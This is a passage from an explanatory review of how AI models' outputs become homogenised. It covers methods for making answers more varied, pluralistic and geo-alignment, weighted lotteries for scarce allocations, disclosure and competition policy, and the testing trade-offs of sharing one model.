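|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 5.28 → 5.49 different answers | 31.9 → 55.2% win rate |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 2.95 → 4.26 different answers | 44.6 → 80.4% win rate |
| *Forty Shades of Blue*, original type of data | Qwen3 8B | 0.132 → 0.185 embedding distance | 62.9 → 62.7% on general tests |
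| *Forty Shades of Blue*, its own data | Qwen3 8B | 0.132 → 0.203 embedding distance | 62.9 → 57.9% on general tests |
| Albalak and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | 12.3 → 11.7 out of 100 | 90.5 → 93.6 out of 100 |

The studies use different measures, so only the direction of change is comparable between them. The result seems to depend on the starting model and the training data, and a developer can't count on getting more variety without losing quality.

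*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) proposes MoDA, a method in which one model learns to play six numbered roles. Each role answers the same request and earns a reward for differing from the closest of the other answers, but only if its answer passes a quality threshold based on the original model's answers to that request. A user who wants one ordinary answer leaves out the role. In 100 attempts at naming a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 for the original.

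MoDA also raised the average score on seven general tests from 62.9 to 73.2 per cent, but about five-sixths of that improvement came from two of the tests. With step-by-step reasoning turned on, variety on one set of creative requests roughly tripled, but quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39. The new answers can also share a pattern. When asked for a well-received book, the original model gave *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The six roles produced six different books, four of which had "Night" or "Midnight" in the title.

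Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Creative Priming* that rewarding a novel answer makes it more common, and so less novel. They therefore leave the answering model unchanged and train a second model to write hints for it. For a story about a time traveller's first impression, one hint was to describe an object that shouldn't exist in that era. With the hint, the model described an obsidian tablet threaded with metal. Without it, the model had begun with a shimmering sky.

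With the hints, an average of 22.8 out of 64 answers to each request were good, unlike the original model's answers and different from one another. DARLING averaged 16.4, even with an extra reward for departing from the original model. The hints also worked on four commercial models not used in the training, which gave 4.5 to 10 times as many distinct answers with slightly better quality. However, the small Qwen model's average quality fell from 90.5 to 85.7, and the method needs a second model to write a new hint for every answer.

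These results mainly show that one model can become less repetitive, not whether models from different companies would become less alike. If many companies used the same classifier or the same source of hints, their models might develop the same new patterns.

### Building for more than one set of values

More varied answers aren't always better, especially when people disagree about what is true or acceptable. *Whose Truth?* (Janowicz, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black and female Nazi soldiers after its developers tried to increase ethnic and gender representation. A model needs some criterion for which kinds of variety are appropriate.

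*Whose Truth?* summarises the three forms of "pluralistic alignment" that Sorensen and colleagues (2024) distinguish. Suppose someone asks whether adult children should support their parents financially.

- Under Overton pluralism, the model sets out all the reasonable answers.
- Under steerable pluralism, it answers from a particular perspective, such as that of a religious tradition the user names.
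- Under distributional pluralism, its answers across many conversations match those of a chosen population. If 70 per cent of that population say yes, about 70 per cent of the model's answers do too.

Overton, steerable and distributional approaches each have a different drawback. An Overton answer can be long, and somebody must decide which views count as reasonable. A steerable model needs information about which perspective the user wants. A distributional model can match the views of a whole population and still give each user only one side. This may suit a simulated opinion survey, but a person asking for advice may never learn that other people disagree. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the problem gets harder when AI systems act for users as well as answering questions.

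Janowicz and colleagues propose "geo-alignment", which takes account of where and when someone asks a question. A system is geo-aligned if, for every question and place, its mix of answers is close enough to the locally appropriate mix. Their example is whether people can buy pseudoephedrine, a decongestant, without a prescription. Rules differ between countries and US states, and athletes may also have to consider doping rules. In June 2025, several AI systems gave only a US-centred answer, and none mentioned doping.

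In their invented example, the right mix for the United States is 80 per cent "with an ID", 15 per cent "requires a prescription" and 5 per cent "careful with doping". They measure the distance from this mix, L, to a system's mix, S, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Σ L ln(L/S).

A system that answers "with an ID" 99.8 per cent of the time and splits the rest equally scores 0.77. One with a mix of 70, 20 and 10 per cent scores 0.03, so it is much better aligned by this measure.

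But a system with the better score can still give someone the wrong answer. Oregon dropped its prescription requirement in 2022, and a system that picked answers at random from the national mix would still tell some people in Oregon that they need one. Avoiding this means using a smaller area and knowing more about the user, which reduces their privacy. Janowicz and colleagues think that nearby places often have similar needs, so a model could estimate what is appropriate where data is scarce. They haven't yet built or tested such a system.

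Adapting answers to the user's location could also hide disagreement. For example, a map of Kashmir that showed only one country's claims would hide the dispute. Google Maps already draws some disputed borders differently depending on where the user is.

### Independent judgements and lotteries

An institution can assess people itself instead of relying on a widely used product, though this takes staff time and may be less accurate. Buying a different product may not help if it fails the same people. When places are scarce, an institution can keep the shared model but draw lots among candidates the model can't reliably distinguish.

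*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) bases its argument on the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, a fairness-based reason for someone to receive a good. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, always choosing the same one ignores the other's claim, while a lottery at least gives both a chance. Broome thinks a slightly weaker claim should still count for something, so he favours a lottery in which stronger claims have better odds.

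The argument is stronger when many institutions are choosing. Suppose three employers can each interview two of the same four applicants, who are almost equally good. If all three follow the same ranking, two applicants get every interview and the other two get none. If each employer draws lots separately, an applicant's chance of missing all three interviews is 1 in 8. The draws have to be separate, because if a supplier reused one draw for every employer, the same two applicants would miss every interview.

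The main objection is that lotteries waste accurate information. If one patient has a 99 per cent chance of surviving with a kidney and another has 1 per cent, a lottery weighted by those chances would still sometimes choose the second. Jain and colleagues attribute a similar objection to the philosopher Brad Hooker, and propose a partial lottery in response. With 100 places and 400 applicants, the top 50 get places outright, the next 100 enter a weighted draw for the other 50 places, and the remaining 250 are rejected.

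In their simulations, a partial lottery of this kind reduced the expected benefit to the institution by about 2 per cent. With more than two institutions, it reduced the share of people rejected everywhere by more than 20 per cent. These figures apply when most claims are close to average and each institution estimates them with a little error.

They also used Swiss data on 78,294 unemployed people to test who should get help finding work. Of the quarter whom the models rated most at risk, about 63 per cent stayed unemployed for at least a year. One lottery used 11 versions of a model, each trained on half the training data. People selected by every version got a place, and those selected by only some entered a draw, with better odds if more versions had selected them. With one type of model, the draw decided about a third of the places, but the share of places going to people who stayed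 unemployed fell only from 64.3 to 64.1 per cent. With another type, it fell from 62.9 to 61.5 per cent.

Lotteries may also weaken accountability. Someone rejected for a low score can ask for an explanation and challenge it, but a losing draw has no reason behind it to challenge, and a biased employer could blame chance. Publishing the rules and recording each draw would help, although the institution would still have to defend how it set the odds. Jain and colleagues also don't want lotteries everywhere. A criminal court, for example, has to decide whether each defendant is guilty, not share out a scarce good.

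### Disclosure and competition

Governments can require suppliers to disclose facts their customers can't find out. A bank that buys two fraud-detection products may have no way to tell that both use the same base model. The most useful disclosures would cover the base model, the main training data, any other model whose outputs went into training, and the dates of updates. Suppliers may object that these disclosures would reveal trade secrets.

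Disclosure would reveal which systems share components, but not whether their results are similar. Whether a model counts as general-purpose under the EU's AI Act depends on how many kinds of task it can do, not on how closely its answers match another model's. To measure outcome homogenisation, a regulator would need decisions about the same people from several institutions. The study of pymetrics could measure it because one company held applicants' records for many employers. Linking such records across companies would be harder and create privacy risks.

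Competition policy can lower prices and make it easier to replace a supplier that fails, but it may do little for variety, since Wenger and Kenett found that models from unrelated developers were similar. A new competitor's model, or a publicly funded one, would probably add more variety if it had different training data or goals. A regulator that counts only model developers could also overlook their dependence on the same cloud companies.

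### The case for sharing a model

One shared model takes less work to test and repair than many separate ones. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain request once in every 100 attempts, on average. Testers need about 300 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing that answer at least once. If ten separate models each have such a flaw, testing each to the same confidence takes about 3,000 attempts in total, and then all ten need repairs. Hedden and Raghavan's argument about removing bias relies on the same advantage.

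Making one model's outputs more varied can also give testers more to check. MoDA, for example, needed penalties for overlong answers and for replying in the wrong language. But Zhang and colleagues found no loss of factual accuracy or safety when they used verbalized sampling to increase variety.

The strength of the case depends on whether separate models would have the same flaws. Suppose testers can make only 300 attempts in total, and each model has a 50 per cent chance of containing a particular flaw. With one shared model, there is about a 2.5 per cent chance that it has the flaw and the testers miss it, which would expose every user. With ten equally popular models and 30 attempts on each, an average of 37 per cent of users are exposed. But if the models' flaws are independent, the chance that everyone is exposed falls to about 1 in 20,000.

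With a fixed testing budget, sharing one model therefore protects more people on average, while using several makes a failure that affects everyone much less likely. The advantage of using several would mostly disappear if the ten models all had the same flaw. Sharing a model protects people only if someone tests it and the repair reaches every copy, including fine-tuned ones.
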